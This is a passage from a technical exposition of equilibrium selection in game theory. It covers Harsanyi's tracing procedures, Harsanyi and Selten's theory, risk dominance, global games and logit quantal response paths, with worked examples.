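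*Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) explains a related method by comparing it to a haunted house whose rooms each have one or two doors. A visitor who enters by the only entrance and can't turn back must end up in a room with one door, because an earlier room would need a third door for the visitor to return to it.

### When the path branches

"Almost all" still leaves out some games and priors. If Bob expects Ann to play A with probability 1 − 0.95/7, about 0.864, instead of 0.5, he would switch to A at the same t ≈ 0.079 at which Ann would switch to B. From there, the path leads to (A, A) if Bob switches, to (B, B) if Ann switches, and to the mixed equilibrium if both start to mix. Herings and van den Elzen call the linear procedure feasible if there is at least one path and well defined if there is exactly one. With this prior, it is feasible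 but not well defined.

A tie at the start is less serious. In an example that Herings and van den Elzen work out, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

The prior gives Top probability ½ and Left probability ¾. Top and Bottom are both worth 1.75 to player 1 against this prior, so at t = 0 any mixture of them is a best reply. Player 2 begins with Left. Once t is positive, player 1 must choose Top while player 2 plays Left. At t = ⅓, Right becomes as good as Left for player 2, whose probability of Left falls from 1 to ¾. After that, player 1 chooses Top with probability (1 + 3t)/(6t), which falls from 1 to ⅔ as t rises to 1. The path can start at many points, but it always ends at the game's only equilibrium.

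Ties are more common than "almost all" suggests. Herings and van den Elzen note that they are usual in the normal form of a game tree, even if the payoffs in the tree are random. Two plans give the same payoff if they differ only at an information set that play never reaches.

### The logarithmic version

Harsanyi's second version, the logarithmic tracing procedure, removes the ambiguity by adding a small term to each player's payoff at time t:

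(1 − t) η Σ log sᵢ(a).

Here sᵢ(a) is the probability that player i gives to choice a, the sum covers all the player's choices, and η is a small positive number. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so every choice keeps a positive probability until t reaches 1. Each player also has exactly one best reply, which changes smoothly as the others' strategies change. When η is small, a choice worth d less than the best one gets a probability of roughly (1 − t)η/d, so better choices are always more likely than worse ones.

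In the game with A and B and the original prior, when η is 0.01, Ann chooses B about 1.6 per cent of the time at t = 0, and Bob chooses A about 0.3 per cent of the time. Ann's probability of choosing B rises from 10 to 90 per cent as t goes from about 0.068 to 0.090, instead of jumping at a single value of t. A smaller η makes the change steeper, and as η goes to zero the smooth path approaches the linear one.

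With the prior that makes the linear path branch, the smooth path has only one continuation. Shortly before the critical moment, the logarithmic term gives Bob a higher probability of choosing A than it gives Ann of choosing B, but Ann's probability of B then rises faster than Bob's probability of A. As η goes to zero, the path leads to (B, B).

Harsanyi stated in 1975 that the logarithmic version gives a unique answer in every game, and that it agrees with the linear version whenever the linear version also gives a unique answer. Herings and Peeters credit Stephen Schanuel, Leo Simon and William Zame with a 1991 proof that the logarithmic path connects the best replies to the prior with exactly one equilibrium. The proof uses algebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomials. Letting η go to zero then shows that a linear path exists. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023)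 use the same kind of term in stochastic games, where play moves between different situations over time. The linear method they build on was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only in generic stochastic games, but with the logarithmic term it reaches one in all stochastic games.

The logarithmic term is harmless only because η vanishes. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study a path without a prior, where the logarithmic term determines which equilibrium is selected. At first the players care only about this term, which makes them choose every action with equal probability, and the weight on the game's payoffs then rises without limit. They consider games in which players get a positive payoff only if they all choose the same action. With two players, the path leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots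 of the two players' payoffs.

This can differ from Harsanyi's answer even if his procedure also starts from equal probabilities. Suppose matching on A gives Ann 10 and Bob 1, while matching on B gives each of them 4. The square roots of the payoffs sum to about 4.16 for A and 4 for B, so Dong and Zhang's path leads to A. In Harsanyi's procedure, Ann starts with A and Bob with B. Ann switches to B at t ≈ 0.43, before Bob would switch to A at t = 0.6, so the path leads to B.

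### Does t describe reasoning?

Harsanyi presented the procedure as a model of how rational players think. He described it in 1975 as an intellectual process in which expectations converge, and the subtitle of *The tracing procedure* (1987) is "A self-correcting reasoning procedure". The game with A and B fits this description well. Ann begins by trusting Bob, notices that he has doubts about her, concludes that A is too risky, and so confirms his doubts.

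No new information arrives as t rises, so the players are not updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule when they give the prior less and less weight. They are also already in equilibrium in the game at each t. The procedure therefore assumes at every step that the players have coordinated, which is what it is meant to explain at the end.

The equilibrium selected also depends on both players revising at the same speed. If Bob's t rose ten times as fast as Ann's, he would reach 0.75 when she was at 0.075, just before she switched away from A. He would switch to A, Ann would keep playing A, and the path would end at (A, A). A common t is a natural convention when nothing distinguishes the players, but rationality alone doesn't require it.

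The parameter t doesn't always rise along the path. Harsanyi and Selten's book has an example, cited by Herings and Peeters, where the path bends and t falls before rising again. If t measured how far the players had got in their reasoning, they would have to return to their old beliefs and then leave them again. It is safer to treat t as part of a calculation that selects one equilibrium consistently and sometimes has a plausible interpretation. Herings and van den Elzen (2002) call the procedure "a nonconstructive method" despite its name, since it defines a path without showing how to compute it. They and others have since supplied algorithms for that.

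### Which priors lead to which equilibrium

Harsanyi stressed that the result depends heavily on the prior. In *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, Liu (2011) asks which priors lead to a given equilibrium and calls them the equilibrium's source set.

In the game with A and B, let a be Ann's prior probability that Bob chooses A, and b be Bob's prior probability that Ann chooses A. If both are above ⅞, both players start with A and stay there. If both are below ⅞, they start with B and stay there. If only a is above ⅞, the path leads to (A, A) when b is greater than 1 − a/7, because Bob then switches to A before Ann switches to B. The same holds with the players exchanged. In the unit square of all pairs (a, b), the priors that lead to (A, A) fill 1/56 of the area, less than 2 per cent. Nearly all the rest lead to (B, B).

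Liu proves that a source set is never empty, because it always contains the equilibrium itself. If the prior is an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply both to the prior and to the others' current strategies, so the path can stay there for every t. Source sets are also closed, so if the priors in a convergent sequence all lead to the same equilibrium, their limit does too. The priors on the border between two sets therefore belong to both. In the game with A and B, that border is also the whole source set of the mixed equilibrium, so an arbitrarily small change in such a prior can lead the path to a different equilibrium.

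A source set need not be convex, so a weighted average of two priors can lead to an equilibrium that neither prior leads to. If Ann is certain that Bob will choose A, and Bob expects her to choose A with probability 0.8, the path leads to (B, B). It also leads there if we swap their beliefs. Halfway between these priors, both expect A with probability 0.9, and the path leads to (A, A).

Because players may be unsure of the prior, Liu also proposes a measure of how firmly a prior is tied to an equilibrium. He applies the tracing procedure to the game at each time t, using the same prior, and finds the smallest t from which it leads to that equilibrium. The stability of the prior is 1 minus this value. In the worked example, (B, B) becomes an equilibrium at t ≈ 0.079, so the stability is about 0.92. For a set of priors, Liu takes the lowest stability in the set and favours the equilibrium for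 which this minimum is highest. If Ann's probability lies between 0.9 and 1 and Bob's between 0.4 and 0.6, every prior leads to (B, B), and the lowest stability is 0.875, when Ann is certain of A. The measure shows how soon the path settles, but players can't use it to decide which set of priors is reasonable.

In larger games the choice of prior matters more. Herings and Peeters generated five random games of each of several sizes and traced each game from five random priors. With two players and two strategies each, all five priors led to the same equilibrium in every game. With four players and six strategies each, the five priors led to 4.8 different equilibria on average. Five games are a small sample, but Herings and Peeters quote an estimate by the economist Andrew McLennan that games of that size have about 2,000 equilibria on average. So although the procedure gives a unique answer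 for each prior, which equilibrium it selects still depends mostly on the prior.

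## Harsanyi and Selten's theory: choosing the prior and a single solution

Since the tracing procedure selects different equilibria for different priors, a theory built on it must also specify how to choose the prior. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, derive the prior from the game itself. They use trembles to exclude empty threats and tracing to choose among the remaining equilibria.

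Van Damme traces the theory to three postulates: the solution must be a single list of strategies, no player may gain by departing from it, and the theory must cover every game. Harsanyi and Selten take the third to mean that the solution may depend only on a game's mathematical structure, not on its history or the players' customs. A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution.

### From a game tree to one solution

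Harsanyi and Selten first convert the game tree into the standard form, which is the agent normal form plus a record of which agents belong to the same player. Treating a player's agents separately keeps the solution sensible at every move, and the record lets all of a player's agents hold the same expectations about the other players.

They then add uniform trembles, so that each agent makes every available choice by mistake with the same small probability ε. An equilibrium is perfect if it survives at least one pattern of vanishing trembles, but selecting a single solution requires a specific pattern, and equal probabilities favour no choice. The drawback is that the solution can then depend on how the modeller lists the choices. In the game where Ann takes a safe payoff of 2 and plays Top or Bottom only by mistake, Bob wants Right against Top and Left against Bottom. If the modeller lists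 Top twice under two names, Ann makes that mistake twice as often, and Bob's solution is Right. If Bottom is listed twice instead, his solution is Left.

Next, Harsanyi and Selten split the perturbed game into cells. A cell is a group of agents whose incentives do not depend on anyone outside it. Outsiders can only rescale the group's payoffs or add a constant to them. The incumbent in the entry game is a cell on its own, because the entrant affects how often the incumbent's decision matters but not which choice is better. They solve the smallest cells first and insert the results into the rest of the game. This gives backward induction, since every subgame of the perturbed tree is a cell.

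Solving cells first also excludes forward induction. In the earlier game, Ann can take a safe payoff of 2 or join Bob for a film or a concert. The evening out is a cell in which the two players' positions are mirror images, so its solution is the mixed equilibrium, where each picks their own favourite with probability ¾. Joining is then worth only ¾ to Ann, so she takes the safe payoff. If she joins anyway, Bob has to regard it as a mistake.

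Within a cell, Harsanyi and Selten merge equivalent choices and delete inferior ones. A choice is inferior if another choice is a best reply whenever the first one is, and is a best reply to some other beliefs as well.

They then list the candidate equilibria by looking for formations. A formation gives each agent a set of choices that includes every best reply to any belief that the others will choose from their own sets, so players who expect one another to stay inside the formation have no reason to leave it. In the A/B game from the previous section, the two smallest formations, (A, A) and (B, B), become the candidates, which excludes the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies the smallest formation is the whole game, and the candidate is the equilibrium that tracing reaches from equal probabilities.

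If there are several candidates, Harsanyi and Selten compare them in pairs. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more from it. Where payoff dominance doesn't decide, they use risk dominance, which favors the equilibrium that is safer for players unsure which of the two the others will play. They keep the least dominated candidates. If these are tied, they average the tied strategies, apply the tracing procedure from that average, and replace the tied candidates with the result.

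The contest between two people who can each be tough or weak ends in such a tie. Its two pure equilibria are mirror images, and their average, in which each player is tough half the time, is itself an equilibrium. So the theory does not determine who should give way. Each player's expected payoff is ½, although either pure equilibrium would give one of them 1 and the other ½.

The solution of the original game is then the limit of the perturbed games' solutions as ε goes to zero. Van Damme notes that the book does not prove that this limit exists, but refers to an unpublished 1977 paper suggesting that it should.

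### The prior for comparing two equilibria

Suppose Ann and Bob know that the solution is either (A, A) or (B, B), but not which. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe the prior as an outside observer's forecast. The observer assumes that Ann expects Bob to choose A with some probability z, and that she picks her best reply to that belief. Not knowing z, the observer treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

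In the A/B game, A is Ann's better choice only if z is above ⅞, so the observer expects her to choose A with probability ⅛, and expects the same of Bob. Both probabilities are below ⅞, so both players start with B and stay there. The path ends at (B, B), which therefore risk-dominates (A, A).

The same calculation gives a rule for any game with two players, two choices each and two strict equilibria, where each player would lose by deviating alone. Ann prefers A if she believes Bob will choose it with probability above θ, and Bob prefers A if he believes Ann will choose it with probability above φ. The observer expects Ann to choose A with probability 1 − θ and Bob to choose it with probability 1 − φ. Ann therefore starts with A if 1 − φ > θ, and Bob starts with A if 1 − θ > φ. Both conditions amount to θ + φ < 1, so the players start with the same choice and keep it.

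If Ann loses a by deviating alone from (A, A) and b by deviating alone from (B, B), then θ = b/(a + b), and φ has the same form with Bob's losses. Substituting these into θ + φ < 1 gives the product rule, by which the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses is risk-dominant. In the A/B game the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for (A, A) and 7 × 7 = 49 for (B, B), so (B, B) is risk-dominant.

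Harsanyi and Selten also derive the product rule from axioms that do not involve observers or tracing. The axioms require that the comparison depend only on the players' best replies, that it be a tie in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria, and that raising a player's payoff at one equilibrium favour that equilibrium. If the two products are equal, rescaling one player's payoffs, which changes no best reply, turns the game into a symmetric one with opposed preferences, so neither equilibrium dominates. Any game with unequal products differs from such a game by a higher payoff at one equilibrium, so that equilibrium dominates.

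### Payoff dominance against risk dominance

The full theory nevertheless selects (A, A) in the A/B game, because Harsanyi and Selten rank payoff dominance above risk dominance. They assume that rational players can rely on each other to recognize and play the equilibrium that is better for both.

Aumann objected in 1990, using this game. Suppose Ann and Bob talk beforehand and agree on A. If Ann plans to keep the agreement, she wants Bob to choose A because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she plans to choose B, she still wants him to choose A, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would propose A either way, so Bob learns nothing about her plans from the proposal. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". In Charness's own experiment, however, when senders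 wrote their messages before choosing, 94 per cent of the players who received a message promising the riskier choice made that choice themselves.

Harsanyi and Selten conceded much of this in a postscript. They wrote that talking may not help, and that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential must build it into the definition of rationality from the start. But doing so assumes the trust that Ann and Bob need without explaining how they get it. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar one and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will too.

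Payoff dominance can also change while the players' incentives stay the same. Subtracting 8 from each player's payoff whenever the other player chooses A leaves the tracing path unchanged, as the previous section showed, but it makes (B, B) the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

In games with more than two players, what is good for everyone may not be best for the players who still have to move. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose between a and b. If both choose a, all three players get 2. If both choose b, they get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If their choices differ, nobody gets anything. Everyone prefers the outcome with a to ending the game, but once player 3 has let the others choose, they both prefer b. Harsanyi and Selten's theory solves cells first, so it selects b in that part of the game, and player 3 ends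 the game at once.

According to Charness, Harsanyi wrote in 1993 that Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to drop the priority of payoff dominance and use risk dominance alone, which favours (B, B). Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, also replaces the pairwise comparison of equilibria. He measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, calculates a theoretical probability for each equilibrium from these measures, and selects the most probable one as the solution.

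### Slightly uncertain payoffs

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) provides the strongest independent support for risk dominance. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. When there are two players with two choices each, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish. This result doesn't require assuming a prior about what the other player will do.

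We can adapt an example of van Damme's to the A/B game. Choosing B now gives a payoff of x against B and x + 1 against A, while A still gives 9 against A and 0 against B. In the original game, x is 7. If x is above 8, B is better whatever the other player does, and if x is below 0, A is better. Suppose x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 9, and Ann and Bob each observe it with an independent error of at most 0.01.

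Both players choose B if they observe a value well above 8. Suppose Ann knows that Bob chooses B whenever he observes more than some number k, and she observes exactly k. Bob's observation is as likely to be above hers as below it, so the probability p that he chooses A is at most ½. The advantage of A over B for Ann is 8p − k, which is then at most 4 − k. If k is above 4, she prefers B at k and also slightly below it. Bob reasons in the same way, so the region in which both choose B extends down to 4. The same argument from the other end extends the region for A up from 0 to 4.

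When x is 7, both players therefore choose B, even though each knows that (A, A) is an equilibrium with higher payoffs. Making the errors smaller doesn't change this. Ann is almost certain of the payoffs, but Bob may think that Ann may think that Bob may think that B is the only sensible choice, and a long enough chain of such beliefs rules out A.

With more than two players, this argument and Harsanyi and Selten's part company. Van Damme and Carlsson study a game in which each of n players can take a safe payoff x, between 0 and 1, or join a project. In its simplest version the project pays 1 if everybody joins and 0 otherwise. The rules that they compare differ in how likely a player thinks it is that all the others will join:

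- Under Harsanyi and Selten's prior, each of the others joins with probability 1 − x, independently, so they all join with probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹.
- With slightly uncertain payoffs, a player on the borderline considers every number of other joiners from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, so they all join with probability 1/n.
- Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen, who modified the theory, have each of the others join with probability ½, independently.

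A fourth rule, also from Güth, compares products of deviation losses directly. The players join if x is below these values:

| Rule | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance** | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| **Slightly uncertain payoffs** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| **Güth and Kalkofen** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| **Product of deviation losses** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

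The first three rules reflect that a project needing everybody becomes riskier as the group grows. The product rule ignores group size, which van Damme and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive.

The result also depends on the kind of uncertainty. In the argument above, both players observe the same x with separate errors. If instead each player has a small, independent chance ε of a private temptation to stay out, joining remains an equilibrium for the others as long as (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least x. For tiny ε, this holds for almost any x below 1, so the uncertainty no longer selects an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson think the right model depends on the situation.

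Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, study games with any number of players and actions in which higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the rest. One strategy profile survives as the errors shrink to zero, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors' distribution.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, apply the approach to bank runs and currency crises. With very many players, each acts as if every proportion of the others were equally likely to join the run or attack. The approach requires that the players not share too much public information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, report the criticism that market prices, which everybody sees, can coordinate the players and bring back several equilibria.

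### Evolution and rare experiments

Risk dominance also emerges in models where players reason little. Van Damme cites work by Michihiro Kandori and colleagues, Peyton Young, and Glenn Ellison, in which players mostly adapt to what others have been doing and occasionally try something else.

Suppose 100 people play the A/B game, and each chooses the best reply to the others' last choices. If everybody chooses A, 13 people switching to B by chance are enough to make the rest follow, but if everybody chooses B, 88 people have to switch to A at the same time. When such chance switches are rare, the population therefore spends nearly all of its time at (B, B) in the long run.

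The long run may be very long, however. If each person experiments one time in a hundred, 13 or more do so in the same round about once in 30 billion rounds. Over any realistic period, a group this large would stay at whichever equilibrium it started from. Smaller groups, or people who interact with only a few neighbours, can move to another equilibrium much sooner.

Hofbauer (1997), in *Equilibrium Selection via Travelling Waves*, uses a spatial model to justify the risk-dominant solution in games with two players and two choices each. For larger games, he finds similarities and differences between his criterion and Harsanyi and Selten's.

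### Are the steps arbitrary?

Van Damme and Carlsson call the Harsanyi–Selten approach "somewhat ad hoc" because it postulates a uniform prior within a fixed scheme of reasoning. In a global game, a similar uniform belief follows from the players' information. Güth objected to the prior's assumption that, with three or more players, each player believes the others will all follow the same equilibrium. He argued that such correlated beliefs can lead to counterintuitive results.

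Uniform trembles can also have odd effects. Van Damme (1990), in *On dominance solvable games and equilibrium selection theories*, found games in which repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves one equilibrium and the theory selects another. A game with the same structure has these payoffs for each player:

| | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
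| **Y** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Z** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

X is always the worst choice. If X is removed, Z weakly dominates Y, which leaves (Z, Z). But if both players intend to choose Y and tremble equally often to X and Z, Y earns 2 more than Z when the other player slips to X and only 1 less when the other slips to Z. The slips to X therefore make (Y, Y) a strict equilibrium of the perturbed game. Its payoff is 2, compared with 1 for (Z, Z), so payoff dominance selects it.

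Van Damme shows that dropping payoff dominance does not solve this problem. In one of his games, three equilibria risk-dominate one another in a circle. Harsanyi and Selten then choose the equilibrium whose strategies are best replies when all three are equally likely, no matter how lopsided the pairwise comparisons are. This again selects an equilibrium that repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies removes. The flaw is less serious than it looks, because Dekel and Fudenberg's argument justifies only one round of deletion, and (Y, Y) survives that round.

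Another problem is that the solution can jump when the payoffs or probabilities change slightly, because a different step of the theory then determines it. In a model of a seller who may be offering a forged work of art, the price jumps at some parameter values, and Güth and Selten admitted that they had no plausible intuitive explanation for this.

Harsanyi and Selten's best defence is that they built the theory to match results they already had reason to accept. One was Nash's 1953 proposal to solve bargaining problems by maximising the product of the two sides' gains. Van Damme and Carlsson quote their remark that this agreement with Nash "is not an unintended by-product of our theory". The theory also gives sensible answers in other bargaining games. When two people divide a dollar and one has an outside option worth α, that person gets the larger of ½ and √α, so an option worth less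 than a quarter of a dollar makes no difference. When a seller who places no value on an object faces buyers who each value it at 1, the price is ½ with one buyer and ⅗ with two.

Some arbitrariness is unavoidable. Van Damme reports a result by Henk Norde and colleagues about consistency, which requires that if some players are committed to their part of a solution, the rest of that solution must solve the game left to the others. For any Nash equilibrium, one can construct a larger game whose only equilibrium contains it. Ann and Bob choose A in the equilibrium of one such game and B in the equilibrium of another. A consistent theory has to solve both larger games, so it must accept both (A, A) and (B, B) once the additional players are committed. Norde and colleagues prove that Nash equilibrium is the only consistent theory that always gives an answer and has a lone player maximise their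 payoff. Any theory that selects a single equilibrium, or even refines Nash's concept, must therefore give up consistency.

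## Noisy players: the logit path and why it can miss perfect equilibria

Harsanyi and Selten need two devices, trembles and tracing, to reach a single solution. A later approach tries to do this with one. Players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, and as they grow more careful their behaviour follows a path to one equilibrium. In some games that equilibrium is not perfect, even though every choice keeps a positive probability along the path.

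### Better replies instead of best replies

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best replies with probabilities that rise smoothly with expected payoffs. In the most common version, player i makes choice a with probability

pᵢ(a) = exp(λ uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ)),

where the sum covers all of the player's choices b, and λ measures the player's precision. A choice worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely when λ is 1 and about 148 times as likely when λ is 5. When λ is 0, payoffs have no influence and all choices are equally likely. A logit equilibrium is a list of strategies that satisfies this formula for every player at once, so the players are noisy but have correct beliefs about how noisy the others are.

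The formula can be derived by assuming that players misjudge payoffs. Each player adds an independent random error to the expected payoff of each choice, then picks the choice that looks best. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) restates the standard result that errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, produce exactly these probabilities. The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, so players with higher precision λ tend to misjudge payoffs less.

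In the entry game, the logit equilibrium at λ = 1 has the entrant coming in 64 per cent of the time and the incumbent planning to fight 22 per cent of the time. At λ = 3, these probabilities are 95 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Fighting is worse for the incumbent than accommodating whenever entry has positive probability, so the incumbent plans to fight less than half the time, which makes entering worth more than staying out. The entrant therefore enters more than half the time in every logit equilibrium with λ above 0, which rules out the equilibrium where an empty threat to fight keeps the entrant out.

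### From uniform play to one equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey used this idea to select an equilibrium. Their method starts at λ = 0, where every player chooses uniformly at random, and follows the logit equilibria as λ grows. In Ann and Bob's A/B game, if each player chooses A with probability P, then A is worth 8P − 7 more than B. At P = ½ this is −3, so both players choose A less often as λ rises from 0. P falls to about 0.41 at λ = 0.1 and 0.03 at λ = 0.5, and the path ends at (B, B).

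At λ ≈ 4.57, a new logit equilibrium appears with P about 0.97, and it splits in two as λ increases. One branch approaches (A, A) and the other approaches the mixed equilibrium with P = ⅞. Both branches lie on a curve that never meets the path from uniform play, much as (A, A) and the mixed equilibrium lay on a separate curve in the tracing procedure.

The path selects one equilibrium for much the same reason as the tracing path does. For almost all payoffs, the curves of logit equilibria never branch, and uniform play is the only solution at λ = 0, so the curve that starts there must continue to arbitrarily large λ. A choice that stays worse than another by some fixed amount d is at most exp(−λd) times as likely. This bound goes to zero as λ grows, so the path can only end at a Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, extends the argument from the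 logit formula to other smooth rules that make better choices more likely and put nearly all probability on best replies as λ grows.

The path from uniform play is called the principal branch, and researchers also use it when they need a single prediction at a finite λ. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026), for example, fits data only to points on this branch, because the equations may have several solutions at the same λ. Multiple solutions can occur even in games with one Nash equilibrium, such as some prisoner's dilemmas, according to *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023).

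Exact symmetry can make the path branch. In the contest where two people each choose to be tough or weak, each being tough half the time is a logit equilibrium at every λ. At λ = 4, two more curves split off, one towards each pure equilibrium. Zhang proves that in a symmetric game the selected equilibrium must be symmetric, so the path continues to the mixed equilibrium. If Ann gets 0.49 instead of 0.5 from being weak, then from the start she is slightly more likely than Bob to be tough, and the path ends with Ann tough and Bob weak.

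### A relative of the tracing procedure

Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, gave an efficient way to follow the path numerically and interpreted it as an analogue of the tracing procedure. The resemblance is easiest to see if we write the logit formula as the solution of a maximisation problem. A player who maximises

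(1 − c) × expected payoff − c Σ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a)

chooses with exactly the logit probabilities for λ = (1 − c)/c. The second term is entropy, which is largest when all choices are equally likely. At c = 1 only entropy counts, and at c = 0 only the real payoffs do.

The tracing procedure shifts weight in a similar way, but away from a prior. A logit player responds to the other players' actual strategies from the start and gradually becomes less random. The logit path therefore needs no prior, although giving every choice equal weight at the start has a similar effect.

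The rise in λ also has a natural interpretation as learning, since players who see the results of their choices should judge payoffs more accurately. Zhang reports that estimates of λ usually increase during an experiment. But λ, like t, can fall for a while along the path, and players who are learning would have no reason to follow it there.

Turocy concluded that in two-player games with two choices each, the path reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, provided the choice rule satisfies a monotonicity property. This is easy to check for symmetric games such as the A/B game. The risk-dominant choice is the better reply to uniform play, so both players favour it as soon as λ rises above 0, and each makes it more attractive to the other. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that the result does not always hold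 for asymmetric games.

The logit path can end at an equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. Consider a game in which matching on A gives Ann 10 and Bob 1, matching on B gives each of them 4, and mismatching gives both 0. The products of deviation losses are 10 for A and 16 for B, so (B, B) is risk-dominant. Against uniform play, A is worth 3 more than B to Ann, while B is worth only 1.5 more than A to Bob, so Ann moves towards A faster than Bob moves towards B. Once she chooses A more than 80 per cent of the time, at λ ≈ 0.46, Bob prefers A too, and the path ends at (A, A).

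Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by 10 changes no best reply and leaves (B, B) risk-dominant, because both products grow tenfold. But Bob's preference for B at the start is now worth 15, so he moves first, and the path ends at (B, B). In utility theory, a player's payoffs have no natural unit, so there is no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, identify the ratio between the two players' payoff differences as the parameter that matters here. Multiplying both players' payoffs by the same number only rescales λ. They argue that a common λ makes sense when the players come from the same population, as they do when an experimenter assigns roles at random. Payoffs also have a common unit in a laboratory where both players earn money. They show that in some coordination games every noise rule that treats players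 and choices symmetrically selects the same equilibrium, which partly answers the complaint that the logit formula is arbitrary.

### Noise at every move of a game tree

The logit path can even end at an empty threat when we apply it to the normal form of a game tree. Suppose that the entrant gets only ½ if the incumbent accommodates, and that we measure the incumbent's payoffs in units 40 times as large, so that −1, 1 and 2 become −0.025, 0.025 and 0.05. At λ = 10, the entrant comes in 9 per cent of the time and the incumbent plans to fight 49 per cent of the time. At λ = 20, the entrant comes in only 0.7 per cent of the time, and the incumbent still plans to fight almost half the time.

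The incumbent's gain from accommodating is 0.05 times the probability of entry. That probability shrinks exponentially as λ grows, so the gain falls much faster than λ rises, and the incumbent's plan moves back towards fighting and accommodating with equal probability. A 50 per cent risk of a fight deters the entrant, because its expected payoff from entering is then −¼. The path ends with the entrant staying out, which is not subgame perfect. With the incumbent's original payoffs, it ends at (Enter, Accommodate).

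McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, avoid this by giving each information set its own agent, as Selten did. Each agent applies the logit formula to the payoffs it expects once play has reached its information set, taking into account the noise of all other agents, including the same player's other agents. The incumbent now compares 0.025 with −0.025 however rare entry is. It fights with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.05λ)), which falls below ⅓ at λ ≈ 14, and entry is profitable for any higher λ. At λ = 100 the incumbent fights 0.7 per cent of the time and the entrant almost always enters.

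In *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010), Turocy states that if a sequence of agent quantal response equilibria converges as λ goes to infinity, its limit is a sequential equilibrium. Every choice has positive probability at every finite λ, so the limiting beliefs are consistent. If a choice is worse in the limit than another at the same information set, its probability goes to zero. By Cao and Dang's one-move check, this is enough for sequential rationality.

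McKelvey and Palfrey found that, for almost all game trees, the path from uniform play selects one sequential equilibrium. The software package Gambit computes this path with Turocy's methods. Sequential and extensive-form perfect equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs, so the path usually ends at a perfect equilibrium too, except in some games with exact ties.

### Vanishing noise is not a tremble

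In the following game, player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R whatever player 1 does. Player 1 always gets 1 from T, but gets 1 from B only if player 2 plays L, and 0 if player 2 plays R.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Any mixture of T and B is a Nash equilibrium together with L. Only T is perfect, because B is weakly dominated.

At precision λ, player 2 plays R with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(λ)). Player 1 gets 1 from T and 1 − r from B, a difference of r, and so plays B with probability 1/(1 + exp(λr)).

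| λ | Probability of R (r) | λ × r | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.4999 |

The probability of B never falls below 0.43, and it tends to one half. As λ rises, the standard deviation of player 1's errors shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, but the probability of a mistake by player 2 shrinks much faster, roughly like exp(−λ), and so does the payoff difference between T and B. At λ = 5, that difference is 0.0067, while player 1's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.26. The limit, in which player 1 plays T and B with equal probability, is a sequential equilibrium because T and B are equally good once player 2 never errs, but it is not perfect.

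In Selten's perturbed games, player 1 responds exactly to player 2's mistakes, however rare, and so chooses B only by mistake. The logit formula makes a worse choice rare only when the payoff difference times λ is large, so player 1 would have to be far more precise than player 2 to choose B only rarely. When player 2's λ is 5, player 1 needs a λ of about 690 to choose B only one time in a hundred. When player 2's λ is 10, player 1 needs about 100,000.

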